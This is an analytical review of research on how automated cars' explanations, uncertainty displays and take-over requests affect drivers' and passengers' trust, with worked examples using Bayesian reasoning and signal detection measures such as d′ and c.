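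Comfort and safety don't always conflict. In another experiment, Koo and colleagues (2016) found that explaining the car's action in advance made drivers less anxious and more alert. Those drivers still did some of the driving, and the car braked when a collision was imminent. Du and colleagues suggest that such braking is especially unsettling without an explanation because it doesn't match what the driver is doing.

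The 2015 experiment is better evidence than a questionnaire because it measured how people drove. But driving safely with the automation is a different skill from recognising its mistakes. People who heard both explanations may simply have been better prepared for what the car did next.

### Seven seconds before or one second after

Du and colleagues studied the timing of explanations. On one drive, their simulated Level 4 car explained each action seven seconds in advance, and on another it explained each action within a second afterwards. Each drive lasted six to eight minutes and included three surprises, such as an approaching police car. The car always handled these surprises reasonably.

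People trusted the car most when it gave explanations in advance. But their average trust across the two drives with explanations was about the same as in the drive without any. Körber and colleagues (2018) also found no significant gain in trust when the car explained a take-over request afterwards.

The timing may not account for the whole difference, because the surprises differed between drives. On the drive with advance explanations, for instance, the car slowed down for an oversized vehicle, and on the drive with late explanations it changed lanes to avoid a truck that had stopped abruptly.

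Advance notice could also help a driver catch mistakes. If she hears seven seconds ahead that an oversized vehicle is blocking the road, she has time to look for it and can step in if there isn't one. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 97 metres in that time. An explanation after the event comes too late for that, although it might affect how closely she watches next time. However, the participants had no such mistakes to find and only rated the car.

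On a fourth drive, the car asked for permission before it acted. People gave it lower ratings for intelligence and trust than the car that announced its actions. Du and colleagues suggest that it may have seemed less capable because it couldn't decide for itself. People may have been right to see it as less capable, since one of its questions, "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", implied that it was having trouble reading the road.

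### When the explanation is wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and colleagues measured how much wrong explanations matter when the driving stays the same. Participants, whose average age was 24, watched 10- to 30-second videos of an automated car dealing with events such as roadworks, a flat tyre or a pedestrian running into the road. Each person rated nine scenes in three versions.

In the accurate version, the car might announce that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. In the second version, it gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. In the third, it also described its own action wrongly, and announced that it was merging right when it was braking. The table shows the average ratings on scales from 0 to 10, and how often people said they would rather rely on the car than take control.

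| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

A wrong reason lowered comfort by about one point, and a wrong description of the action lowered it by about another three quarters of a point. Confidence in the car's driving fell by more than two points in all, which surprised the researchers. Participants saw the same scene three times, which made the wrong explanations easy to spot and may have enlarged these differences. The study recorded only ratings, and even the choice between relying on the car and taking control was hypothetical.

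Whether people were right to lose confidence in the driving depends on where the explanations come from. If the car uses the same perception system to steer and to explain, a wrong explanation is a useful warning. For example, a car that announces a cyclist when the person is a pedestrian may also be planning for someone who moves faster. But if a separate program composes the messages, its mistakes reveal little about the driving, and people who lose confidence because of them trust the car too little. A passenger can't tell which kind of car she is in. Kaufman and colleagues suggest showing separate indicators for the explanations and the driving, but note that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

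People also seem to have considered what a mistake would have led to. The researchers compared harmless wrong descriptions with ones that would have meant a crash if the car had done what it announced. Satisfaction and confidence were almost half a point lower for the dangerous ones. Comfort was 0.38 points lower, but this difference could be due to chance, so the paper overstates the result when it describes people as "far less comfortable".

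Even when the explanation was accurate, people were less willing to rely on the car in scenes that seemed more dangerous. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, each extra point of perceived harm went with 0.43 points less comfort and a drop of about seven percentage points in the share who would rely on the car. The car drove well in the dangerous scenes too, so people were responding to how much they could lose. That is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to rely on a car, but it isn't the same as judging how well it drives. Omeiza and colleagues list Ha and colleagues (2020) among those who found that explanations increase trust, but a message that reassures people on a quiet street may not do so when they feel in danger.

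By contrast, people were more willing to rely on the car in scenes they considered difficult to drive. Perhaps they doubted they would do better themselves.

People trusted automated cars in general about as much after the experiment as before, despite all the wrong explanations. They did feel they understood less well why such cars make their decisions. Their doubts seem to have applied to the particular clip, which is roughly what Lee and See meant by specificity.

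### Vague messages that hide mistakes

Manufacturers could make explanations too vague to be wrong. Omeiza and colleagues tested this with 39 people, who each took three rides of about four minutes in a simulated Level 4 car. The car announced what it had detected and why it was acting.

On one ride, the car gave vague messages. It called every car, bicycle and motorbike a "vehicle" and every pedestrian a "road user", and it never mentioned the colour of a traffic light. On the other two rides, its messages were specific enough to reveal any mistakes in what it had detected. On one of these, 1 of 22 messages was wrong, because the car mistook another car for a van. On the other, 12 of 24 messages were wrong. For example, the car mistook pedestrians for cyclists and reported that a green traffic light was switched off. The mistakes did not affect its driving, and it obeyed the rules and avoided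 collisions throughout.

Passengers couldn't take over, but they could press a button when they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The ratings in the table are averages on 7-point scales.

| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wanted to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

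Omeiza and colleagues found that people felt about equally safe with vague messages and with specific ones that were nearly always right. They had expected people to feel safest with the vague messages. Some people disliked the vague messages, and one would have preferred to hear whether the traffic light was red or green.

People felt about one point safer with the vague messages than with the half-wrong ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. They were clearly less anxious with the vague messages, though, and less inclined to take over. Vagueness therefore had no benefit for passengers when the car detected things well but kept them calmer when it detected things badly, so a manufacturer with a poor perception system would have the most to gain from vague messages.

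One passenger's comment shows how this could lead to over-trust. When the car's messages used general words like "vehicle" and "road user", the passenger wrote, "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". The car didn't understand its surroundings any better, but passengers couldn't tell from its messages when it was wrong.

### Why more anxiety can mean better judgement

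Suppose nine out of ten cars have good perception and get 5% of their specific messages wrong, while the tenth has a fault and gets half of them wrong. A passenger who gets into one of these cars should start by assuming a 10% chance of a fault. If she then hears ten messages and notices that three are wrong, the odds that the car is faulty become

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.5³ × 0.5⁷) / (0.05³ × 0.95⁷) ≈ 1.24

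This is a probability of about 55%. She has good reason to be more worried than when she got in.

Now suppose she hears ten vague messages. Both kinds of car would correctly announce a "road user" whether it was a pedestrian or a cyclist, so the messages don't help her tell the cars apart, and her estimate should stay at 10%. She will be equally comfortable in the good car and the faulty one. Specific messages could make her more comfortable in the good car and less comfortable in the faulty one, so her trust would match what the car can do. Averaging her comfort across both cars would hide this difference.

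The anxious passengers in the experiment did not necessarily have calibrated trust, because the car drove safely on every ride. But after four minutes in it, they could not know that its mistakes would stay harmless, so their anxiety was a reasonable response to what they had heard.

The kind of mistake also matters. Mistaking a van for a bus rarely makes a difference, but a car that fails to detect that a traffic light is working might stop or go at the wrong time. A passenger who worries equally about both mistakes becomes more nervous without being much better informed. Some passengers did make this kind of distinction, and praised the car for detecting obstacles and responding properly even when it misidentified them.

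Anxiety about a car's mistakes is useful only to people who can act on it. One passenger on the ride with many mistakes wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to make sure the car was making the right decisions. Such vigilance would be excellent in someone supervising a Level 2 car, but a passenger in a Level 4 car can only complain or choose another taxi next time. Omeiza and colleagues therefore think that developers and remote operators could use details of minor mistakes that passengers may not need.

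### Showing how sure the car is

Drivers who get specific explanations still have to spot the car's mistakes themselves. An uncertainty display is meant to warn them when the car is likely to make one.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) and Beller and colleagues (2013) were among the first to test such displays on drivers. According to Du and colleagues, the two studies between them found greater trust and acceptance, better awareness of the situation and better knowledge of the car's limits. Kunze and colleagues (2019) used an animated heartbeat to show several levels of uncertainty. Omeiza and colleagues report that it helped people calibrate their trust and made them more aware of the situation. In a second study, Kunze and colleagues moved the signal to the edge of drivers' vision, so they didn't have to watch the instruments and the road at once. This reduced their workload and improved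 how they took over control.

Trust doesn't always rise when people learn that a system is unsure, and it may fall, according to work by Stowers and colleagues (2020) cited in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023). Well-calibrated trust should fall when the system is unsure and rise when it is sure, so a change in average trust is a poor guide to whether an uncertainty display works.

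To be useful, an uncertainty display must also show low confidence when the car is likely to make a mistake. Suppose a car faces 1,000 situations and mishandles ten of them. Its display shows low confidence in eight of those ten and in 40 of the 990 that it handles well. The chance of a mistake is 8 in 48, or about 17%, when the display shows low confidence, and 2 in 952, or about 0.2%, when it doesn't. The driver has a good reason to watch more closely when confidence drops. But five out of six drops are false alarms, so she may learn to ignore them.

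Mistakes the car makes while the display shows high confidence are a worse problem, because the display encourages the driver to relax just before them. Suppose she would catch seven of the ten mistakes without a display. With a display, she would catch 90% of those that come with a warning, but only 40% of those that don't.

| Mistakes that come with a warning | Mistakes she catches |
|---|---|
| No display | 7 |
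| 8 of 10 | 8 |
| 6 of 10 | 7 |
| 4 of 10 | 6 |

On these assumptions, a display that warns her of fewer than six in ten mistakes is worse than no display. Cars may well make mistakes while their estimated uncertainty is low. BlueCruise, by design, didn't slow down for the stationary vehicles in the two fatal crashes, so an uncertainty display might have shown high confidence until impact.

Omeiza and colleagues (2025) recommend that cars communicate how confident they are as well as what they have detected, but none of their three rides included such a display.

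### Too many messages, and what silence means

More detailed explanations take longer to hear and understand. Taylor and colleagues describe research on systems that can show people a plan, the reasoning behind it and its expected outcome. When time was short, people who got all three trusted the system more than people who got only the plan and the expected outcome, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse. The reasoning therefore added trust that wouldn't help a driver. This result seems to conflict with Koo and colleagues' finding that adding the reason made driving safer, but a two-word reason such as "obstacle ahead" takes much less time than an account of how a system reached its decision.

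Designers could also have the car talk less often. *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared two policies with 41 people aged 19 to 30, who sat in the passenger seat of a simulated Level 4 car. Sometimes they watched the road, and sometimes they used their phones. Under one policy, the car announced every event immediately. Under the other, it announced an emergency vehicle immediately, delayed two less urgent messages by 20 seconds, and did not announce three events, including a pedestrian crossing the road while the passenger was watching.

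People found the selective car less interruptive than the talkative one (2.14 against 3.71 on a 7-point scale). They trusted the two cars about equally on average (4.96 and 4.95), but found the talkative car's messages more useful (4.51 against 3.71). In the pedestrian scene, people rated usefulness 4.71 with the message and 2.39 without it, although they could see the pedestrian for themselves.

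Their comments suggest why they valued a message about something they could already see. One person said that hearing about the emergency vehicle "confirms that the car noticed the event too", and another said that silence removed evidence of this. If a car announces every pedestrian it detects, a driver who hears nothing as someone steps into the road knows that the car may have missed them. But she can't tell whether the car has missed the pedestrian or just left out an unnecessary message if it usually keeps quiet about pedestrians in plain view.

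Selective messages therefore make the ride more pleasant at the expense of the one signal that could reveal a missed pedestrian. That may be a good bargain for a passenger, but it is a bad one for a supervisor. (A small light that came on for each detected pedestrian might give the supervisor the same information without interrupting her, though she would have to look at it.)

The more people trusted automated cars beforehand, the more appropriate they found the selective policy compared with the talkative one, with a very high correlation of 0.79. If a car let people choose how much it talked, those with the most trust would probably choose the fewest messages, and so have the fewest chances to find out that their trust was misplaced. The car in Hamid and colleagues' study always responded properly to the events, so the study can't show whether this would happen.

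### What people do when messages are unreliable

Most of these experiments recorded what people felt, and only two of the six below recorded how they took over the driving.

| Experiment | What was sometimes wrong | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Nothing | Ratings |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Explanations | Ratings and a hypothetical choice |
| Omeiza and colleagues | Explanations | Ratings, eye movements and presses of a button that didn't affect the car |
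| Hamid and colleagues | Nothing | Ratings and pupil size |
| Taylor and colleagues | The voice's information | Responses to take-over requests, and ratings |
| *When more is less* | The voice's information | Take-over time, steering and smoothness, and ratings |

Taylor and colleagues put 30 people in a simulated Level 3 car with a voice that gave them information about the drive. The voice was always accurate for some people and right 67% of the time for the others. Each person drove with two versions of the voice. One explained what was happening and why, and the other gave the reason only if the driver asked.

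People with the accurate voice took over faster when the car asked them to. They also obeyed more of the requests, but only with the version that gave reasons only when asked. Taylor and colleagues call this obedience "behavioral trust", but it is trust in the voice, and it led people to drive for themselves. Someone who trusted the car's driving too much might ignore the same request. The result does show that people appropriately adjusted their behavior to how accurate the messages had been. But a driver who has heard several false statements may also respond late to a genuine request.

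*When more is less*, a study of 48 people in a simulated Level 3 car, reports the opposite effect on take-over speed, with people taking longer to take over when the voice was more reliable. They may have become complacent, or they may have watched the road more closely with the less reliable voice and so needed less time. The contrast between the two voices may also have influenced them, because each person experienced both levels of reliability, whereas Taylor and colleagues' participants experienced only one. Both results make sense, so take-over time alone doesn't show whether a driver's trust is calibrated.

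Older findings are mixed on whether more information helps people cope with an unreliable system. Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment by Entin and Entin (1996) in which people identified targets with an automated assistant. With more information about how it worked, they performed best when the assistant was reliable and worst when it wasn't, as one would expect if the information had made them trust it in both cases. But Seong and Bisantz (2008) found that more information reduced the harm done by an unreliable system. In other studies, people given more information lost less trust in such a system. People should lose trust in a system that really is unreliable, though the researchers might count the smaller loss as a success.

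*When more is less* compared low, medium and high amounts of information, and its participants came closer to calibrated trust. With the medium amount, people trusted the voice more, found the task less demanding and were more aware of the situation, but only when the voice was reliable. The extra information didn't raise their trust in an unreliable voice, but it also didn't make them more aware of the road when the voice was unreliable and a driver would most need that awareness.

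## Do people intervene when they should?

The score d′, or z(H) − z(F), combines a driver's hit rate (H, the share of the car's failures in which she intervenes in time) with her false-alarm rate (F, the share of well-handled events in which she intervenes anyway). The same two rates give a second score, which measures how reluctant she is to intervene at all:

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

If the response criterion, c, is zero, a person is as likely to miss a failure as to interrupt good driving. If c is positive, she is biased towards not intervening.

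Both scores come from signal detection theory, which Wixted (2026) explains in *Signal Detection Theory* using the example of recognising faces. Applied to driving, the theory assumes that every event gives the driver some impression that something is wrong. This impression is stronger on average when the car is failing, but it varies, so a harmless event sometimes looks worse than a real failure. The driver picks a threshold and intervenes whenever the impression exceeds it. The distance between the average impressions for failures and harmless events is d′, and c is how far her threshold lies from the midpoint between them. An explanation moves the averages apart if it is informative, but if it merely reassures her, it raises her threshold.

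### A hundred events

Suppose a car meets 100 events, such as merging lorries and badly marked junctions, and handles 90 well but fails in 10. A manufacturer tests three designs on similar drivers. The first has a brake but no explanations, the second adds explanations, and the third, the "calibrating" design, adds explanations that make the car's mistakes easier to see. All the figures are invented.

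| | Needless interventions (of 90) | Needed interventions (of 10) | Missed failures | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control only | 27 | 7 | 3 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Explanations added | 9 | 4 | 6 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Calibrating design | 9 | 8 | 2 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

With control only, the hit rate (H) is 0.7 and the false-alarm rate (F) is 27/90, or 0.3. The corresponding z-scores are 0.524 and −0.524, so d′ is about 1.05 and c is 0. With explanations, H falls to 0.4 and F to 0.1. The z-scores are then −0.253 and −1.282, so d′ is about 1.03 and c is about 0.77.

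The explanations have made people calmer but no better at telling failures from good driving. They intervene 13 times instead of 34 but miss six failures instead of three, so fewer interventions don't prove that people's trust is better calibrated. Drivers with the calibrating design intervene more often than those with ordinary explanations (17 times against 13) because they catch twice as many failures.

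The ordinary explanations prevent 18 needless interventions but cause three more missed failures, so they do more good than harm only if a missed failure is less than six times as bad as a needless intervention. This might be true when the failure is taking a slow route. But if a missed failure means hitting a pedestrian and a needless intervention means braking for a moment, the explanations make the car more dangerous.

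The percentage of correct decisions would be misleading here. It is 70% with control alone, 85% with explanations and 89% with the calibrating design, but a driver who never intervened in any of the 100 events would score higher, at 90%. Wixted criticises researchers for relying on such percentages, which mix how well people discriminate with how readily they say yes.

Tests of what drivers know have the same problem. A driver who believes her car can do everything will correctly answer every question about an ability the car really has. *Assessing Drivers' Mental Model of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Huang, Yan and He, 2023) explored using d′ and c instead of percentage scores in these tests, partly because researchers had calculated the percentages in different ways, which made their studies hard to compare.

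### Too few failures to count

Ten failures are too few to estimate a driver's hit rate precisely. By a standard calculation, a driver who catches seven of ten might catch anywhere from 40% to 89% of failures in the long run, and one who catches four of ten might catch anywhere from 17% to 69%. These ranges overlap so much that a single driver's results couldn't show that the explanations had harmed her. Her false-alarm rate is much more certain because there are 90 cases in which the car does well. With 27 false alarms in those 90 cases, the range is 22% to 40%.

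Observing enough failures to judge one driver's trust is even harder on real roads. If a car makes a mistake every 8 to 17 hours, as one tester expects of Tesla's system, a driver needs 80 to 170 hours to experience ten. Making a simulated car fail more often would put people on their guard, but researchers can give many people one failure each and calculate the share who intervene. That share helps compare designs, but it can't show which drivers have calibrated trust.

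Some experiments can measure only the hit rate or only the false-alarm rate. Wixted calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people in only one of the two possible situations, because someone who always says yes will look perfect if yes is always the right answer. The crashes on Volvo's test track give only a hit rate. The car in Avgousti's thesis never needed help, so any button press was a false alarm.

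Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failure. A car that passes a cyclist with a metre to spare hasn't hit anyone, but many drivers would have moved over. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, proposed a method for events that lie between a clear signal and none, in which both the event and the response can count partially. Researchers might rate the close pass as 0.7 of a failure and a light touch on the brake as 0.4 of an intervention. They could then score the driver's response as 0.4 of a hit, 0.3 of a miss and 0.3 of a correct decision to leave the car alone. The ratings still depend on somebody's judgement, but researchers don't have to call the car's behaviour simply right or wrong.

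Walker and colleagues make a more basic objection, that a driver's own continuing assessment of whether her trust fits the car's abilities reveals more about how, why and when people use automation than an objective measurement of that fit. Counting also treats some sensible behaviour as a mistake. In their example, a driver prepares to resume driving because she expects a take-over request, which may well be a sign of good calibration. If she takes the wheel just before the request and the car would have coped, this counts as a false alarm. This is a good reason to interview people as well as count what they do. But interviews can't replace the count, because a driver may sincerely believe she judges the car well and still miss most of its failures.

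### Thirty young men and five failures

Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, calculated d′ for 30 men aged 18 to 26 who had never used driver assistance. The men used a desktop simulator with a steering wheel and pedals to drive along a motorway with obstacles, first at Level 4, then manually, then at Level 2. Each drive had 20 events. In the automated drives, five were hazards that the car failed to deal with and 15 needed no response, although the display sometimes gave a false warning.

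| | Level 4 | Level 2 | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times braked, out of 20 | 8.73 | 7.93 | 20.00 |
| Average time to brake (seconds) | 3.95 | 3.45 | 2.60 |
| d′ | 0.28 | 0.80 | not calculated |

The men braked about equally often at both automated levels, but they were clearly better at braking for the right events at Level 2. Even there, where they knew they had to supervise, their scores correspond roughly to missing two of the five failures and braking needlessly five times. At Level 4, the scores correspond to missing two or three failures and braking needlessly six times, which is not much better than braking at random.

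It is less clear why the men did better at Level 2. Tang and colleagues had told them that the Level 4 car would handle everything, so the men had little reason to look for failures. At Level 2, they lost points for braking needlessly and saw the car's information on a tablet beside the instruments instead of on the windscreen. The Level 2 drive also always came last, when the men had had the most practice, although d′ showed no sign of changing during a drive.

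With only five failures, catching three instead of two raises a driver's d′ by about 0.5, which is as large as the average difference between the two levels. Any one driver's score is therefore mostly noise, though the average over 30 people is reasonably informative. Because z(1) is infinite, Tang and colleagues used a standard correction that treats five catches out of five as 90%.

The men's stated trust in automation before the drives did not reliably predict how their d′, reaction time or attention to the instruments differed between the automated levels. These three measures were also almost unrelated to one another, so a man who looked at the instruments more was not noticeably better at spotting failures or quicker to brake. Tang and colleagues conclude that calibration has several separate parts. That may be right, but scores based on only five failures are so noisy that they would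 correlate weakly with almost anything.

They also found that men who were more trusting of other people tended to trust automation less beforehand, yet lost more time at Level 2 relative to their own manual driving. A man whose score for trust in people was one standard deviation higher lost about 0.6 seconds more. Tang and colleagues call these men "wary but complacent" and suggest that such drivers treat the car as a teammate who will do its share. This was one of several exploratory analyses of a small group, so the finding needs to be replicated before it is used in car design.

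The men braked about a second later in both automated drives than in the manual one, even after the researchers accounted for the effect of practice. Part of the delay may be the time it takes to decide whether the car will handle the obstacle, which the men didn't have to do in the manual drive because they braked at every obstacle.

### Trust and reliance after a failure

People's trust can change several times on one journey, and a questionnaire at the end would miss these changes. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, asked 40 people eight times per drive how much they trusted the car at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also recorded where people looked and when they switched the automation off.

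The participants drove the same 33 km of motorway three times in a simulated Level 3 car and could watch YouTube on a tablet. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. On the second, it rained heavily, and the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told people that half their payment depended on how well the drive went, but paid everyone in full afterwards.

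| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual take-overs per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

People's behaviour changed along with their trust. They had no information about the system's limits, so they must have responded to the weather, the drifting or the money. All three changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. This matters because only the drifting was evidence about the car's steering. Rain is also a sensible reason for caution because it can affect a car's sensors, but a threatened loss of pay makes a mistake more expensive without making it more likely.

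Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. Watching the road more was certainly appropriate. It is harder to say whether the extra take-overs were, because a slight drift within the lane was not itself dangerous. The researchers had designed it as a hint that something worse could happen. Taking over during a drift was strictly a false alarm, but it was arguably a sensible precaution.

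On the third drive, the car failed seriously. It swerved into the neighbouring lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time, either near the start of the drive or near the end. Trust dropped by roughly a third after the first swerve, and the drop did not differ significantly between early (31%) and late (35%) swerves. Among people who experienced the swerves early, trust was rising again ten seconds after the second one ended, and it eventually recovered completely. They also watched the road more after the failure, then about as much as before.

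Whether drivers were right to trust the car fully again depends on why it had swerved. The two early swerves came about 5 km apart, and the remaining 24 km were uneventful. If a fault were still causing swerves at random, once every 5 km on average, the chance of driving 24 km without one would be less than 1%, so the quiet stretch would be good evidence that the fault had gone. But if the car swerved because of something on the road, such as worn lane markings, a quiet stretch with good markings would be no evidence that it could handle worn ones, and drivers should have become wary again as soon as the markings got worse. An explanation could have helped because the drivers didn't know the cause.

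Ebinger and colleagues worry more about the time before trust returns, when drivers miss the benefits of a system that is working again. They suggest displays or tutoring to help people readjust. Such help would need to speed up the return of trust only once the cause of the failure is gone, and slow it until then.

They also noticed that stepping in was harder for people watching a video, who had to pause it by hand before or after dealing with the car's swerve. A screen in the car could pause the video automatically if it received a signal, but the car can't send one for a mistake it hasn't detected.

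### Deciding whether to follow the car's advice

In a take-over, the car may also recommend what to do. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, modelled how well people decide whether to follow such advice. They first asked 315 people to rate the outcomes of different choices from −10 to 10, with the ends standing for extremes such as causing a death or saving a life. In one task, the car reports whether a vehicle is approaching from the driver's blind spot at a junction, and the driver decides whether to avoid it. The average ratings were as follows.

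| | A vehicle is coming | No vehicle is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Don't avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

Suppose the car says there is no need to avoid anything, and its advice is right with probability p. The expected value of each choice is

Follow the advice: 2.77p − 3.96(1 − p)

Avoid anyway: 0.25p + 5.57(1 − p)

If the car is right 90% of the time, following its advice is worth 2.10 and avoiding anyway is worth 0.78, so the driver should follow it. If the car is right 60% of the time, following is worth 0.08 and avoiding 2.38. The two are equal when the car is right about 79% of the time. A driver who thinks the advice is more likely right than wrong may therefore still be right to ignore it, because a collision is much worse than a short wait.

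Zhang and colleagues tested 54 people in a simulator. Participants heard how accurate the car was (60%, 90% or 99%) and made their choices by pressing a key, with no time limit. They took 3.5 seconds on average. The value of their choices, which Zhang and colleagues call the Actual Achieved Gain, was only 15.4% below the value of the best choices, the Optimal Perceived Gain. Participants followed the advice more often when the car was more accurate, as they should.

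Another 54 people had to decide quickly, with a car described as 90% accurate.

| Time to decide | Shortfall from the best possible value |
|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 24.4% |
| 1.5 seconds | 38.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 48.8% |

With half a second to respond, people followed the car's advice more often in the junction task. When deciding whether to overtake or which route to take, they more often chose the cautious option. One participant had given up weighing the advice and said, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." Drivers who have learned how reliable their car is may therefore be unable to use that knowledge in an emergency.

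The participants couldn't see into the blind spot, so they had no way to tell whether the car's advice was right in a particular case. In signal detection terms, the junction task tested whether they set a sensible threshold but didn't measure d′, their ability to tell good advice from bad. The "best possible" choices also depend on how people rated the outcomes. If they had rated failing to avoid a real vehicle at −10 instead of −3.96, the car's advice would have to be right 86% of the time before it was worth following. Pressing a key is also much simpler than steering out of somebody's way.

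In a follow-up with eight people, the researchers tried to improve hurried decisions by playing three beeps before the advice. People achieved 79.0% of the best possible value when the beeps sounded only in situations where earlier participants had decided badly, compared with 40.5% when the beeps always sounded and 29.0% when they never did. One participant said that constant beeping made people indifferent to it. These figures come from far too few people to be trusted, but they fit the common experience that people stop listening to an alarm that goes off all the time.

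### Take-over requests that give a reason

Drivers usually respond to a take-over request. In experiments on a test track and public roads, a notable number of drivers crashed into an object while supervising a highly reliable car, but nobody did when the car issued a take-over request before the same event. To improve on the request alone, an explanation has to help drivers take over sooner, drive better afterwards or learn what the car can't handle.

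Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, studied which kind of takeover request people prefer. At Saarland University, 23 people aged 21 to 29 played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards a construction site. Another road user behaved dangerously, for instance by weaving between lanes. Participants experienced four versions of the request in varying order, and in every version a beep signalled that they should take over. In the versions with advance notice, a voice spoke 30 seconds before the car reached the construction site, and the beep followed 15 seconds later.

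| Request | Average rank (1 = best) | Ranked first by | Felt time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 0 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 2 | 5.53 |
| Advance notice, then beep | 1.87 | 8 | 2.48 |
| Advance notice with explanation, then beep | 1.70 | 13 | 5.35 |

More people ranked advance notice with an explanation first than any other version. But it was not reliably more popular than advance notice alone, so the extra 15 seconds may account for most of its appeal. People also felt much less rushed with advance notice alone. Eight said the version with an explanation took too long or told them too much, and one preferred notice alone because it let them judge the situation for themselves.

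An explanation that came after the beep could interfere with taking over. One person understood that it was time to take over, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me". The explanation caused this failure to intervene, rather than any problem with the person's trust in the car.

Trust did not differ significantly between the four versions, and the only workload measure that did was time pressure. The pandemic closed the university before Wiehr and colleagues could test all 48 participants they had planned for, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Their results cover preferences, trust and workload but not how fast or how safely people took over, so we can't tell whether the most popular request was also the safest.

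That much notice may not be available very often either. Wiehr and colleagues acknowledge that a car can't predict 30 seconds ahead that somebody will run a red light. It could use a map to anticipate roadworks, or receive warnings from other cars about an erratic driver.

A simulator experiment gave 20 people the reason for each take-over request afterwards and gave 20 others no reason. Each person had three take-overs, some with a more obvious cause than others. The explanations made people feel that they understood the system better, but didn't increase their trust in it or make them accept it more readily. After a take-over caused by roadworks, trust fell in the group with explanations and stayed the same in the other.

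This fall in trust may be appropriate, and not a reason for a manufacturer to leave out the explanation. A driver who learns that her car can't handle roadworks ought to trust it less near them. If she still trusts it as much as before on an open motorway, the explanation has made her trust more specific. To find out whether this had happened, the researchers would have needed to test the same people near another set of roadworks and then on a clear road.

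People can feel better informed without knowing more about the road. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information in a take-over request with a version that presented none. In this online study of 225 people, the information improved subjective ratings, but abstract information didn't improve measured awareness of the situation.

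### When the car gives no warning

Researchers call it a silent failure when the car misses a hazard, or plans a path into one, and issues no take-over request.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether displays could help with such failures. The 48 participants were experienced drivers familiar with driver assistance, and each used one of four displays in a simulator, by day or at night. The first display drew coloured boxes on the windscreen around everything the car had detected. The second drew the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds as a green line, with a shaded area for braking. The third combined the boxes and the path, and the fourth showed neither.

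In normal driving, the displays correctly showed what the car had detected and intended. When the car failed, they might show no box around a pedestrian, or a green line running straight through him. Some hazards were in plain view, such as a parked car pulling out. Others were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board, and the driver had to guess from the board that somebody might step out.

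Showing drivers what the car had detected made them most aware of the situation, while showing them what it was going to do made them trust it most. According to the analysis, the displays improved take-overs by making drivers more aware. If that is right, the display that increased trust most was not the best one for helping drivers catch silent failures.

The evidence that the displays helped by making drivers more aware is weaker than the evidence that they made a difference. Wang and colleagues chose which display each driver saw, but could not control how aware each driver was, so the more aware drivers may have taken over better for other reasons, such as being more attentive in general. They also measured awareness by asking drivers about it, and a driver who has just avoided a pedestrian has good reason to say she was aware of him.

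## What control should a passenger have when the car needs no supervisor?

Nobody in a Level 4 taxi has to catch its mistakes, so a passenger's controls serve different purposes from a supervisor's. They let her ask for a gentler ride or get out when she feels sick, and having them may make her willing to ride in the first place. Some controls would also let her make a safe manoeuvre dangerous.

### The cost of an override and the cost of refusal

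A passenger who grabs the controls has usually not been watching the road. She might look up from her book, see a lorry alarmingly close and brake, without knowing that another car is right behind. She may also be unfit or unable to drive, since people take taxis when they are drunk, are too young to drive or have never learned.

People may refuse to ride in a car that gives them no control. If the car drives more safely than they do, their refusal is under-trust, and they keep driving themselves at greater risk. They also miss the uneventful rides that might change their minds.

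An override can prevent crashes by persuading more people to ride in automated cars, but needless overrides can also cause crashes. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people would have ten crashes a year if they all drove themselves, but only four if they all rode in automated cars without passenger controls. If half of them refuse to ride, the drivers have five crashes and the riders have two, for a total of seven. The operator then adds an override, and 700 people ride. If needless overrides raise the cars' crash rate from four to five per 1,000 people, the total falls to 6.5. If they raise it to six, the total rises to 7.2, and the override causes more crashes than it prevents.

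A control is worth adding if it persuades many people to ride and causes few crashes. A full override is unlikely to be the best choice by that standard. In the forecasting experiments, people cared a lot about having some control over the algorithm but much less about how much they had, so a modest control might attract nearly as many riders with far less risk of a crash.

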